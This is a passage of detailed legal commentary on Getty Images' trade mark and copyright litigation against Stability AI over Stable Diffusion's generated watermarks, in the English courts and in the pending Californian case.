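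The misspelling that defeated Getty under section 10(1) therefore mattered little under section 10(2). A user might notice the extra "i" in "imaiges" and still recognise the name as Getty Images. The judge did not think any of the three watermarks was garbled enough to alert users to a problem.

The judge based her conclusions for each class of user on her earlier findings about what a watermark means. She found that a significant proportion of people who downloaded the model or used the Developer Platform would assume a connection between Getty and Stability, such as a training licence. A significant proportion of DreamStudio users would assume the same, or that Getty had supplied the picture. Stability accepted that the same factors decided this question and the earlier one, which it had lost, so it had little left to argue. Section 10(2) does not require evidence that anyone was actually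 confused, so the shortage of such evidence did not help Stability.

The iStock watermarks that infringed under section 10(1) also infringed under section 10(2), so Getty would still win on them if a higher court decided that the signs or the goods were not quite identical. For the Getty Images marks, Getty succeeded only on the ground of confusion.

Getty probably proved infringement by v2.1 only. At the end of her discussion of confusion, the judge found infringement by "Model v2.1". In the final summary of her judgment she referred instead to "v2.x", which would include v2.0, but said that the finding was based specifically on the temple garden picture from v2.1. No sample came from v2.0, and both sides had accepted that Getty must prove its case version by version. The case for including v2.0 is that v2.1 continued its training, and the judge had found that UK users of both received Getty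 Images watermarks.

The choice between these readings affects which users the finding covers. The judgment describes v2.0 as available on DreamStudio, but does not describe v2.1 that way. If the finding covers only v2.1, it may depend entirely on people who downloaded the model or used the programming interface. These users best understood why watermarks appeared, and their confusion came from a mistaken belief about licensing. One of them, who posted the temple garden picture, did not say whether they thought Getty had agreed to the training.

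The iStock finding has a firmer basis because it covers DreamStudio users of v1.4, many of whom would not have known why a watermark had appeared. The finding also does not require proof of confusion.

### The final results

CMS reports that Getty proved double identity only for v1.x and only for the ISTOCK marks, which matches the judgment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* describes Getty's trade mark success as "very limited". That is also fair, because the judge limited her findings to the sample pictures and did not find that every watermark from an infringing version was unlawful. She said it was impossible to know how many similar watermarks users had generated.

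Her two accounts of the double identity finding also differ slightly. At the end of her discussion of section 10(1), she based it on the spaceships picture alone, because nobody knew which version of the model had made the dreaming picture. In her final summary, she named both pictures. The first account fits better with her insistence on proof for each version, but Getty wins on either account.

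Stability asked the High Court of Justice for permission to appeal on three main grounds, none of which was the comparison of the marks.

The table shows the results under all three grounds. Getty's claim under section 10(3) failed for every version. "Interface" means Stability's programming interface.

| Version | Mark | Route | Section 10(1): double identity | Section 10(2): confusion | Section 10(3): reputation |
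|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.x | Both | Download from CompVis | Stability not responsible | Stability not responsible | Stability not responsible |
| v1.x | ISTOCK | Interface; DreamStudio for v1.4 only | Infringed | Infringed | Not infringed |
| v1.x | GETTY IMAGES | Interface; DreamStudio for v1.4 only | Not proved | No finding, because Getty made no specific case | Not infringed |
| v2.0 | GETTY IMAGES | Download, interface and DreamStudio | Not proved | Unclear: covered by the final summary's "v2.x", but no sample picture | Not infringed |
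| v2.1 | GETTY IMAGES | Download and interface | Not proved | Infringed | Not infringed |
| v2.0 and v2.1 | ISTOCK | All | Not proved | Not proved | Not infringed |
| SD XL and v1.6 | Both | All | Not proved | Not proved | Not infringed |

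## The claims based on reputation

Getty brought its last trade mark claim under section 10(3), which protects well-known marks from damage and from businesses that exploit their appeal, even without confusion. Mrs Justice Smith rejected this claim for every version of Stable Diffusion. A single infringing watermark had been enough for the other two grounds, but damage to a famous brand usually depends on how many people see the sign and how they react, and Getty had little evidence of either.

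### What Getty had to prove

Section 10(3) of the Trade Marks Act 1994 originally covered only goods and services unlike those of the mark's owner. European judges extended the protection to similar and identical goods in 2003, and the UK amended the Act in 2004. Getty could therefore rely on section 10(3) even though AI pictures are similar to what it sells.

In the Court of Appeal's *Thatchers Cider Company Limited v Aldi Stores Limited* (2025), Lord Justice Arnold listed nine conditions for a claim based on reputation. Several, such as use in the course of trade, also apply to the other two grounds. One condition, a link between the sign and the mark, does not appear in the Act; European judges added it. A link exists if the sign calls the mark to mind. The requirement ensures that the sign causes the injury, but a link does not prove that any injury has occurred.

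Stability admitted that Getty's marks had a reputation, did not contest that the public would link the generated watermarks to those marks, and did not argue that it had due cause. The only remaining issue was injury, which could be dilution, tarnishment or unfair advantage. Getty also had to show that the economic behaviour of people who buy or license pictures had changed, or was seriously likely to change.

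Stability relied on Arnold's remark in the cider case that a change in customers' behaviour "requires evidence". The judge called the remark shorthand, because European case law lets a court deduce such a change from the probabilities and from normal practice in the trade, though not from "mere suppositions". The judge's reading helped Getty, which could not point to a customer who had behaved differently because of a watermark.

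In its written case, Getty alleged a change in behaviour only for dilution, and Stability argued that the other two claims should therefore fail. The judge thought Getty should have addressed the point but was reluctant to decide the claim on a technicality. Stability had not raised this objection in its Defence, and its lawyers had been able to question Getty's witness David Stanley about the alleged harm. The judge considered all three injuries on their merits.

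### Dilution

A mark is diluted when other people's use weakens its power to identify its owner's goods. Typically, a name that used to bring one business to mind immediately no longer does.

Getty argued in its written case that customers would use Stable Diffusion to make pictures like Getty's without paying a licence fee. The judge called this unsustainable. There was no evidence that anyone had used the model in this way, and a trade mark claim could only concern pictures with a watermark. A "crafty consumer" who tried this would go to some trouble to avoid one watermarked picture and end up with another, probably a distorted imitation. Someone who had deliberately tried to copy a Getty picture would also know why the watermark was there.

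This argument would have failed even with more evidence, because the law requires a change in consumers' behaviour that results from the use of the sign. Getty may well lose customers to image generators, but it would lose them because of usable pictures without watermarks, since a watermark makes a generated picture a worse substitute for Getty's.

Taylor Wessing found it interesting that Getty did not argue that people would use the model to remove watermarks from Getty's previews. That would be a more realistic way to avoid a fee, but the firm doubts that a UK court would treat removing a mark as using it.

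Getty did not mention the licence fee argument in its closing. It argued instead that its marks were so distinctive that a "proliferation" of watermarked pictures would inevitably weaken them. The judge accepted that a clear watermark would bring Getty strongly to mind, and said that in a more conventional case this might go a long way towards proving dilution. But she had found only three pictures with watermarks similar enough to Getty's marks. Other pictures would probably have been similar enough too, but she could not tell how many of them UK users had received.

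She also saw no sign that the watermarks would continue to spread. Getty had failed to prove its case against SD XL and v1.6, and it made no allegations about newer models such as SD3.0 and SD3.5, which Anilkumar Bandari, Stability's director of engineering, had described. She found no evidence that a real user had generated an iStock watermark after January 2023 or a Getty Images watermark after March 2023.

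The March date is hard to reconcile with the very distorted Getty watermark that a Reddit user posted in October 2023, although that picture may have been older. Version 2.1 was also still available to download. The judge said this added nothing, but someone could still get an infringing watermark from that version, so the problem was not entirely in the past. However, occasional watermarks from an old model fall far short of the proliferation that Getty alleged.

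Stability chose not to argue that any infringement was trivial, but that did not help Getty here. Getty still had to prove dilution, and the number of watermarks was part of that proof.

### Pornographic and violent pictures

Tarnishment occurs when the public may see the defendant's goods in a way that makes the mark less attractive. Most of Getty's closing argument on section 10(3) concerned this injury. Getty said the classic example was putting a company's name on a pornographic picture.

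The experts agreed that LAION-5B, the source of the training data, contained sexual and violent pictures, and that a model trained on them could produce more. The model card for v1.4 warned that the model was unfit for use in products without extra safety measures. Stability filtered sexual material out of the data for v2.0, but Professor Brox accepted that this had not fully solved the problem. Stephan Auerhahn, a former Stability engineer, said that v2 and SD XL produced pornography less often than v1 but still occasionally did.

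The filters on Stability's own services also had gaps. In April 2024, after a professor reported that they were easy to get around, a staff member wrote that two colleagues had produced explicit pictures on DreamStudio "in like two seconds". People who downloaded the model could remove the safeguards.

Getty argued that if the model produced both pornography and watermarks, it was likely to have produced them together. Whether that is likely depends on how common each one is. The following example is the author's, not the court's, and its figures are invented. It uses the 425,000 UK DreamStudio prompts assumed earlier, and supposes that half of all watermarks are clear enough to bring Getty to mind and that one in 100 watermarked pictures is pornographic.

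| Share of prompts that give a watermark | Expected watermarks | Expected pornographic pictures with a clear watermark | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 425 | 2.1 | 88% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 42.5 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.25 | 0.02 | 2% |

Stability's test of 1,000 real prompts on v1.4 could not rule out any of these rates. Whether Getty's argument was right therefore depended on the actual rate, which neither side had measured.

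In Getty's own tests, Emma Varty used two prompts that asked for a "news photo" of the singer Miley Cyrus at an awards ceremony. Versions 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 of the model produced 19 pictures that had Getty Images watermarks and showed Cyrus exposing parts of her body. Stanley said they could be considered pornographic. Getty's websites also had real photographs of Cyrus that were unsuitable for viewing at work, but Getty argued that these were different because a performer chooses what to wear and how to pose for a real photograph, but not for a generated one.

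Stability replied that Getty's side had generated at least 1,000 pictures of Cyrus, and only 19 had watermarks. That is still nearly one in 50, a high rate if it also applied to other celebrities. The judge had accepted that real users might type "news photo", and she agreed that someone could have prompted v2.1 with that phrase and a pop star's name and received a similar picture.

But she could not tell whether Cyrus was typical. Varty had started from a list in Getty's American lawsuit that put captions naming Cyrus first, and nobody explained why. The photographs on Getty's websites might also explain the result. If Stability's count was right, all the watermarked pictures of Cyrus were also revealing, which suggests that the model may have learned both features from the same photographs. In that case, the tests are weak evidence about celebrities of whom Getty has no such pictures.

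The judge also gave weight to the lack of complaints. She had accepted that users would discard an ordinary picture spoiled by a watermark without complaining, but thought they would react differently if an innocent request produced pornography with Getty's name on it. She would have expected to see such a reaction on social media, in messages to Getty or in Stability's internal chats, but found no example.

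People who ask for pornography are less likely to complain, so watermarked pornographic pictures could have existed without anyone reporting them. But the judge accepted Stability's argument that such users would see the watermark as "an artefact associated with their own peccadillos", not as a message from Getty. That is convincing for the person who wrote the prompt, but not for someone who later sees the picture online without knowing the prompt. However, the judge had already rejected the idea that users would share watermarked pictures, and Getty had no example of anyone sharing a pornographic one.

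The claim was weaker still for other pictures. Getty had no example of a pornographic picture with an iStock watermark. Its tests produced no violent pictures or propaganda, so it relied on the model cards and the picture of Donald Trump behind bars. The judge attributed that picture to v1.5. There was also no evidence that v1.x had produced watermarked pornography through Stability's own services, and Stability was responsible for those versions only when they were used through those services.

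### The attempt to rely on child sexual abuse material

Getty also tried to extend the tarnishment claim to child sexual abuse material. Its written case had referred only to "pornography, violent imagery, and propaganda". At a hearing on 30 April 2025, Stability complained that this was too general. Getty agreed to identify its examples, and it listed the pictures of Cyrus.

On 30 May, Getty sent Stability a written opening argument saying that the LAION datasets contained child sexual abuse material. Stability objected on the evening of 6 June. Getty accused Stability of trying to avoid a "PR disaster", according to World IP Review's *Getty v Stability AI trial stalls over disturbing images issue*. On 9 June, the first day of the trial, the judge ruled that the allegation was not part of Getty's case. She thought that a general reference to pornography did not obviously include criminal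 material, and that Getty should have made such a serious allegation expressly.

Getty applied on 11 June to add the allegation, and the judge refused. *Getty vs. Stability heads to UK Court of Appeal over child-abuse material* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the judge also warned of limited resources and told Getty to explain how it could continue without jeopardising the trial.

Getty appealed against the first of these rulings but not the second. Lord Justice Arnold and Lord Justice Males dismissed the appeal from the High Court of Justice on 16 June, two working days after Getty filed it, though they disagreed with part of the judge's reasoning. "Pornography" is a broad word, and in Arnold's view Getty's original wording could have included child sexual abuse material. But Getty had later narrowed its case by choosing examples to explain what it meant, and these showed an adult celebrity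 in a state of undress.

Males added that the court had never given directions for handling such material at trial. The material is illegal to possess, so directions would have been necessary if both sides had understood it to be part of the case.

The refusal kept Getty's most disturbing allegation out of the trial, but it probably did not change the outcome. Getty would still have needed evidence that such pictures had carried its watermark. Getty also accepted that people who ask the model for this material commit the offence themselves, which would have supported Stability's argument that users do not blame Getty for images they deliberately asked for.

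### False and distorted photographs

Getty also said its watermark guarantees that a news photograph is genuine. Heather Cameron of Getty was worried about deepfakes, meaning altered or invented pictures that spread false information. The judge found no evidence that anyone had used the model to make deepfakes for that purpose.

Getty's argument about propaganda was potentially its strongest on reputation. Someone who invents a news event might want the watermark because it makes the picture look authentic, so the assumption that nobody wants a watermark or shares a picture with one is least secure for propaganda. One example of a fake that newspapers or social media users had mistaken for a Getty photograph would have been far more useful than more test pictures, but Getty offered none.

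Getty made a related complaint that the model distorted the photographs it copied, but this depended on the copyright claim over generated pictures, which Getty had dropped. Getty also argued that ugly pictures would damage its reputation for quality. The judge accepted that this was a real concern, but her discussion shows that tarnishment was hard to prove because the model produced a different image each time.

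The judge looked at two pictures from v1.2, made with the prompts "news photo of MTV VMAs" and "Obama, news photo". Both pictures and their watermarks were badly distorted, and the watermark appeared twice on each. A viewer would probably realise that Getty had nothing to do with them. To damage Getty, a picture has to have a legible watermark and be bad enough to reflect poorly on Getty, but convincing enough for people to connect it with the company. She thought v1.x and v2.x might be able to produce such pictures.

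If a manufacturer puts a famous logo on a shoddy bag, one bag shows what every customer sees, because all the bags have the same logo and the same faults. Stable Diffusion's pictures and watermarks vary, so one picture is little evidence of what the next will look like. Getty therefore needed either a real picture that met all these conditions or an estimate of how often the model produced one. The judge had neither, and she had already declined Getty's late request for findings on particular "news photo" pictures.

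### Unfair advantage

A business takes unfair advantage of a mark when it rides on the mark's "coat-tails", using the mark's appeal to sell goods without paying for the work that created that appeal. The owner need not suffer any harm. Courts are most likely to find an advantage unfair if the defendant intended it, but the objective effect of the use can be enough without intent.

The claim in the cider case succeeded. Thatchers had spent more than £2.9 million promoting its cloudy lemon cider. The supermarket Aldi modelled its own version on that cider and asked its designers for "a hybrid of Taurus and Thatcher's", Taurus being Aldi's brand. Aldi sold £1.66 million of its cider between mid-May and December 2022, and the Court of Appeal noted that there was no evidence Aldi had spent anything promoting it. Osborne Clarke explains that the court found Aldi had clearly taken unfair advantage.

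According to CMS, Getty argued that the appeal of its marks would transfer to Stability through the watermarks. But Stability had not wanted the watermarks and had tried to filter them out from v2.0 onwards. The judge found that Stability had not intended to benefit from the marks, and that it had not objectively benefited, since users would not want watermarked pictures.

Section 10(3) protects the reputation of Getty's name, not the value of its photographs, even though Stability may have gained a great deal from training on them. Getty could have made a better argument from the judge's findings on confusion. If users thought that Getty had licensed the training, they might have felt safer using Stable Diffusion for paid work, and Stability would then have benefited from Getty's name without intending to. Getty would still have needed evidence that the watermark had encouraged somebody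 to choose the model or keep using it.

### Whether the law or the evidence defeated Getty

The licence fee argument and the unfair advantage claim failed largely because unwanted watermarks do not help anyone sell pictures. The rest of the claim failed on the evidence. The judge accepted that she could infer harm without direct proof, and she overlooked the gap in Getty's written case. She said that pornographic pictures with watermarks would be "good and persuasive evidence of tarnishment" if UK users had received them by accident.

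Taylor Wessing considers the lack of evidence on probability particularly significant. Getty's experts could have taken a sample of the 243 million DreamStudio pictures, counted the watermarks, judged how many were legible and recorded what was in the pictures. A larger set of "news photo" tests, with celebrities chosen at random, could have shown whether the results for Cyrus were unusual.

Besides those figures, Getty needed evidence about its customers to prove a change in economic behaviour. It could have surveyed picture editors, showing them realistic watermarked fakes and asking whether they would still rely on a Getty watermark or pay the same for a licence. The courts refer to normal practice in the trade, so evidence of how newsrooms respond when they doubt a supplier's pictures would also have been relevant. Instead, Getty relied on the concerns of its own staff. Stanley accepted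 that when he called the Cyrus pictures a "real risk", he was describing the severity of the harm, not its likelihood.

### Passing off

Getty had said that passing off would succeed or fail with the trade mark claim. The trade mark claim partly succeeded, but the judge did not rule on passing off.

The judge was not sure that the trade mark and passing off claims matched. A Stable Diffusion user sees the watermark only after downloading the model or signing up for a service. Trade mark law can take account of confusion at that stage, but arguably passing off generally cannot. There may be an exception where people buy goods to mislead someone else and the trader deliberately profits from this. Getty had not addressed the point and said only that its success on trade marks would also prove misrepresentation and damage.

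Getty might also have struggled to prove damage, since it had just failed to prove any injury under section 10(3). But passing off has its own test for damage, which proof of lost licence fees might have met.

The judge left the passing off claim undecided because she could not see what it would add to the infringements she had already found. She had invited both sides to make further submissions when she sent them her draft ruling, but neither did.

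## Remedies, the appeal and the American claim

Getty's trade mark win gave it a promise from Stability and the right to claim damages, but the case as a whole left it with an immediate legal bill of almost £4.4 million. The trial dealt only with liability, so Mrs Justice Smith held another hearing on 16 and 17 December 2025 to decide what should follow from her ruling.

### Relief, damages and costs

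Getty asked the High Court of Justice for an injunction extending to Stable Diffusion itself, and for damages or the profits from the infringement. Getty did not get the injunction. Instead, Stability voluntarily gave the court an undertaking (a formal promise) not to infringe Getty's trade marks in future.

Getty also wanted the order to carry a penal notice, a warning that disobedience can lead to a fine or prison. The High Court judge called this "unnecessarily inflammatory". Stability knew what it had promised, and Getty had no evidence about the third parties who supposedly needed the warning. Stability had retired all the versions concerned, so the promise is probably only a small burden unless a newer model starts generating the watermarks. The promise does not affect copies of v2.1 that people have already downloaded.

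The judge ordered an inquiry, a separate stage where the court works out the damages. Getty will have to put a value on infringing watermarks that nobody has counted. If one in 1,000 of the 425,000 UK prompts on DreamStudio in the earlier example had produced an infringing watermark, Getty would need about £10,300 per watermark to match its £4.4 million bill. This rough comparison is the author's own.

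Popple and Acton (2026), writing for Taylor Wessing, call Getty's trade mark victory "financially pyrrhic". CMS reports that the judge thought it unworkable to divide the costs issue by issue. She accepted that Getty was the overall winner on trade marks, but it had lost on almost everything else. She ordered Getty to pay 69.4% of Stability's total costs, with interest. Getty had already accepted that it owed Stability's costs on the copyright and database claims. The first instalment was £4,395,656.89, which implies that Stability's recoverable costs were at least £6.3 million, by the author's calculation.

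The two sides also disagreed about how the order should describe the copyright and database claims that Getty had abandoned. Getty wanted "discontinued" because it feared that Stability would use the word "dismissed" in the United States to argue that a court had already decided those claims. The judge chose "dismissed" because Getty had pursued the claims to closing submissions "at vast expense" and had written that its decision to drop them reflected the oral evidence. She added a note about Getty's withdrawal to the order to prevent the argument Getty feared.

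### Stability's attempt to appeal

When the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, she rejected two further arguments about the average consumer. Stability argued that AI users pay close attention to a watermark, but she had already found that some do. It also argued that it would be illogical for them to take the watermark as a message about who had supplied the picture. She replied that this assumed too much analysis by an ordinary consumer, and that Stability had no evidence for it.

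Popple and Acton thought a Court of Appeal ruling would clarify the trade mark risks of AI output in general, but that Stability's possible grounds of appeal were limited and it might prefer to have no ruling from that court on the subject. Getty had also prepared a contingent appeal against its defeat on tarnishment and dilution, which the court would consider only if it let Stability appeal. By applying to the court directly, Stability would therefore have risked its complete win on reputation to contest findings based on three pictures.

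Stability does not appear to have applied to appeal the trade mark findings. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* and Pinsent Masons both describe the appeal as being about copyright, so those findings were probably not before the Court of Appeal when it heard the case in November 2026.

### The copyright question before the Court of Appeal

Getty's appeal is about secondary infringement. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* explains that this covers later dealings with infringing goods, such as importing them. The claim suited Getty because Getty did not have to prove that anyone had trained the model in the UK.

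According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), Getty had to prove that Stability had imported the model into the UK or dealt in it there. It also had to prove that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew this or had reason to believe it.

Mrs Justice Smith accepted part of Getty's case, holding that an article can be intangible, like a computer file, and that downloading the weights in the UK could count as importing them. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and the weights had never contained Getty's photographs. She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

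Getty relies on a definition in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argues that nobody could have made Stable Diffusion without copying its pictures, so making the model in the UK would have been an infringement, whatever the finished file contains. In its view, the judge added a requirement that is not in the definition and considered only the final weights, ignoring how the developers had produced them. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds because the question was new, important and one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ".

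Popple and Acton think the case is arguable either way. Getty's reading could be very wide, because it might cover anything made with the help of an infringing copy at any stage. The judge's reading has an awkward result too, since a developer could copy pictures abroad without permission and then bring the finished model into the UK without committing secondary infringement. Popple and Acton expected Stability to argue that an intangible model cannot be an article at all, which would defeat Getty's claim for a different reason.

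Even if Getty wins the appeal, the result may apply only to downloads. DreamStudio users used a model hosted on servers outside the UK, so arguably nobody imported the weights. The appeal also leaves open whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of its training pictures, because Getty did not claim that it does.

None of this should affect the watermark findings, which depend on the signs that users saw. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. According to Popple and Acton, the Court of Appeal usually rules within one or two months of a hearing.

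### Public reactions

Both companies presented the November 2025 ruling as a success. Law360 quoted Christian Dowell, Stability's general counsel, as saying that Stability was "pleased" with how the court had decided the "remaining claims". Those claims included both copyright, which Stability won, and trade mark, which it lost in part. Getty welcomed the finding that Stability could not pass responsibility for the watermarks to its users, calling it a "significant win for intellectual property owners". That finding was the most useful part of the judgment for Getty, but it did little to offset the defeat on copyright.

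Law360's headline called Getty's victory "Pyrrhic" on the day of the ruling, six weeks before the costs decision made it financially costly too. CMS thought the costs order left no doubt that Stability was "the clear victor overall". An analysis published by Chambers gives some of the credit to Stability's tactics. It says Stability narrowed the case so much over ten interim hearings that the decision was bound to matter less than people had hoped when Getty sued, and that the trade mark findings were always going to be "at best, subordinate".

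Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) takes a more positive view of the trade mark ruling, predicting "real significance for AI platform design". These assessments are compatible, because the win was worth little to Getty in money or practical relief, but a developer whose current model draws other companies' marks still has good reason to study the ruling.

### The American lawsuit

Getty first sued Stability in the United States on 3 February 2023, in Delaware. The case ran into disputes over jurisdiction and the exchange of evidence, according to Daily Journal's *Getty Images sues Stability AI in SF over alleged image theft* (2025). Stability had asked to move the case to the Northern District of California and admitted that it was subject to the court's jurisdiction there. On 14 August 2025, seven weeks after giving up its main copyright claims in London, Getty dropped the Delaware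 case and filed a new one in San Francisco.

The first of seven claims in Getty Images' *Complaint* (2025) is that Stability copied more than 12 million of the company's photographs. The other six concern the watermarks and cover false copyright information, trade mark infringement, unfair competition and dilution under federal and Californian law. Getty's list of models includes version 1.5 and runs up to version 3.5, so it is much wider than the one in the English case.

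Getty's American complaint reuses some evidence from the English trial, including the Mastodon user's northern lights, the two girls hugging and the Japanese temple garden. It adds a December 2024 investigation by the website Photutorial, which found it "very easy" to replicate the Getty Images watermark. If Photutorial used a recent model, its finding would weaken the impression from the English trial that watermarks had largely disappeared. But the complaint's text does not give the model version or the prompts, and a person trying to replicate a watermark is not an ordinary user. Stability could raise the same objection that defeated most of Getty's test pictures in London.

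Stability asked the court to dismiss all six watermark claims. On 23 April 2026, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (Thompson, 2026) dismissed the claim about false copyright information and let the other five continue. At this stage an American judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim. Stability had not asked the judge to dismiss the copyright claim, although Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reported that it had passed this test too.

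### False copyright information

Section 1202(a) of the US Copyright Act forbids providing false copyright management information, such as the wrong owner's name on a picture, if the person knows it is false and intends it to cause, help or hide copyright infringement. Getty argues that a generated watermark breaks this rule because it names Getty on a picture that Getty did not make. Getty is seeking up to $25,000 for each violation, so the number of watermarks could greatly affect the total.

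Thompson found that Getty had adequately alleged knowledge, because it said Stability was well aware of the watermarks, but had not adequately alleged intent. She thought the complaint appeared to concede that the watermarks were accidental by-products of training, since Getty had blamed "overfitting" for the model's tendency to memorise pictures.

Getty had tried to prevent that reading. In a 6 April filing, Getty Images (2026) said that its remark about overfitting concerned copies of whole photographs and did not explain why the model put watermarks on different pictures. It argued that Stability's intent was clear from its decisions to copy the photographs, train the model on them and carry on after Getty had sued.

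Those decisions may show that Stability intended to use Getty's photographs, but they do not show that it wanted the watermarks to help it do so. Thompson contrasted the case with *Splunk v Cribl*, in which a company had allegedly added false ownership information to hide its copying of software. A Getty watermark is more likely to expose the use of Getty's pictures than to hide it. Thompson gave Getty until 7 May 2026 to amend the claim, and it is unclear whether Getty did.

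Stability's internal messages from the English case could help either side. They support Getty on knowledge, but the staff's efforts to remove watermarks make it harder to prove that Stability wanted them. Those efforts could also count against Stability under section 1202(b), which restricts the removal of genuine copyright information. Getty alleges that Stability removed its watermarks from some pictures, but has not made a separate claim under that section. The work that helped Stability in the English case could be used against it in the San Francisco case if "dewatermarking" meant erasing the banner and keeping the picture, but not if it meant leaving watermarked pictures out of the training data.

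### Confusion and the source of the pictures

Stability argued at a hearing on 7 April that garbled images with Getty's watermark were not trade mark infringement or dilution (Eslinger, 2026, *Stability AI Says Garbled Pics Don't Support Getty Claims*). Unlike the English judge, Thompson did not compare individual watermarks with Getty's registered marks. Californian federal courts weigh eight factors to decide whether confusion is likely, and usually want a full set of evidence first. It was enough for now that consumers "might be confused to some extent". This is a low bar, so passing it is only weak evidence that Getty will win at trial.

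Stability also relied on *Dastar*, a 2003 US Supreme Court decision that stops people from using trade mark law to bring what is really a copyright claim. The court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods on sale, not the author of the ideas or expression in them. Stability said the watermark was part of the picture's content, much as it had argued in London when it compared the watermark to a football badge.

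Getty answered that *Dastar* concerned a company accused of selling someone else's work as its own. Getty alleged the reverse, that Stability had put Getty's name on Stability's pictures. It limited this claim to generated pictures not substantially similar to its photographs, and left the similar ones to its copyright claim.

Thompson agreed that this was "passing off" and that *Dastar* did not bar the claim, and she cited a similar ruling against Cohere over invented newspaper articles. Her conclusion makes sense, but her wording is confusing. She defined passing off as distributing one's own work "without attributing that work to the plaintiff", while Getty objects that the watermark does attribute the work to Getty.

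The Cohere ruling may also matter for free downloads. American law requires that the marks be used "in commerce", and Stability disputed that it had used them that way. When discussing the origin of the pictures, Thompson referred to users who had paid for subscriptions, but many people run Stable Diffusion without paying. Getty pointed out that the judge in the Cohere case had accepted that showing a mark to free users could meet the requirement.

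### Dilution and fame

American law protects fewer marks from dilution than English law does, but requires less proof of harm. In London, Stability admitted that Getty's marks had a reputation, and Getty lost because it could not prove injury. In the United States, a mark must be famous among the general public, which courts describe as being a "household name". Under the federal statute, the owner of such a mark needs to show only that dilution is likely, not that it caused actual economic injury.

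Thompson found it plausible that Getty Images is a household name. She relied on Getty's allegations that it had used the name since 1995, served more than 708,000 customers in a year and handled 2.8 billion searches annually. It also owned eight registered American trade marks. But Getty had not alleged how many consumers recognise its name. Many of its customers are businesses, so it may need a survey of the public to prove fame at trial. Thompson cited a case in which Pinterest lost a dilution claim after a trial, although it had 25 million monthly users.

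Getty expressly alleges in its American complaint that Stable Diffusion can generate child sexual abuse material and thus threatens Getty's marks. This allegation was kept out of the English trial because Getty had not pleaded it there. In the American case, Getty may still need to connect the material with its watermark.

### Intent, money and the timetable

The table sets out the main differences between the two cases.

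| Point | English case | American case |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the facts | A judge | A jury, if there is a trial |
| Confusion | Whether a significant proportion of relevant consumers would be misled | Eight factors, weighed together |
| Damage to a well-known mark | Reputation admitted; Getty had to prove injury and a change in economic behaviour | Getty must prove fame among the general public and likely dilution |
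| Developer's knowledge or intent | Not needed for infringement | Needed for false copyright information; may strengthen the trade mark claims |
| Money sought or ordered | Damages that the court has yet to assess | Includes up to $2 million for each counterfeit mark |

The point in the fourth row could make Stability's response to complaints matter more in California than it did in London. LexBlog's *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI to Proceed* (2026) advises that a trade mark owner may have a stronger case if a developer knew about the marks in its output and did not do enough to remove them. Getty alleges that the watermarks kept appearing after it first sued. Stability can point to the filtering of its later models, but Getty may reply that Stability should have fixed or withdrawn the earlier ones sooner.

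The $2 million figure applies to each counterfeit mark, not to each picture, so Getty would not have to count watermarks. But American law defines a counterfeit as a mark identical to, or "substantially indistinguishable" from, a registered one. A watermark reading "imaiges" might fail that test, as it failed the English test for identical signs. Getty's clearest success in England was with the iStock watermark, but the company that owns the iStock marks in the UK is not a party to the American case, and the complaint describes only Getty Images watermarks.

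The *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California required the two sides to try mediation by 19 October 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that they chose Louis M. Meisinger, a retired judge, as mediator. If they do not settle and the timetable holds, by 13 July 2027 the court will hear arguments on whether to decide any claims without a trial. The jury trial is due to start on 18 January 2028, about five years after Getty began its case in London.
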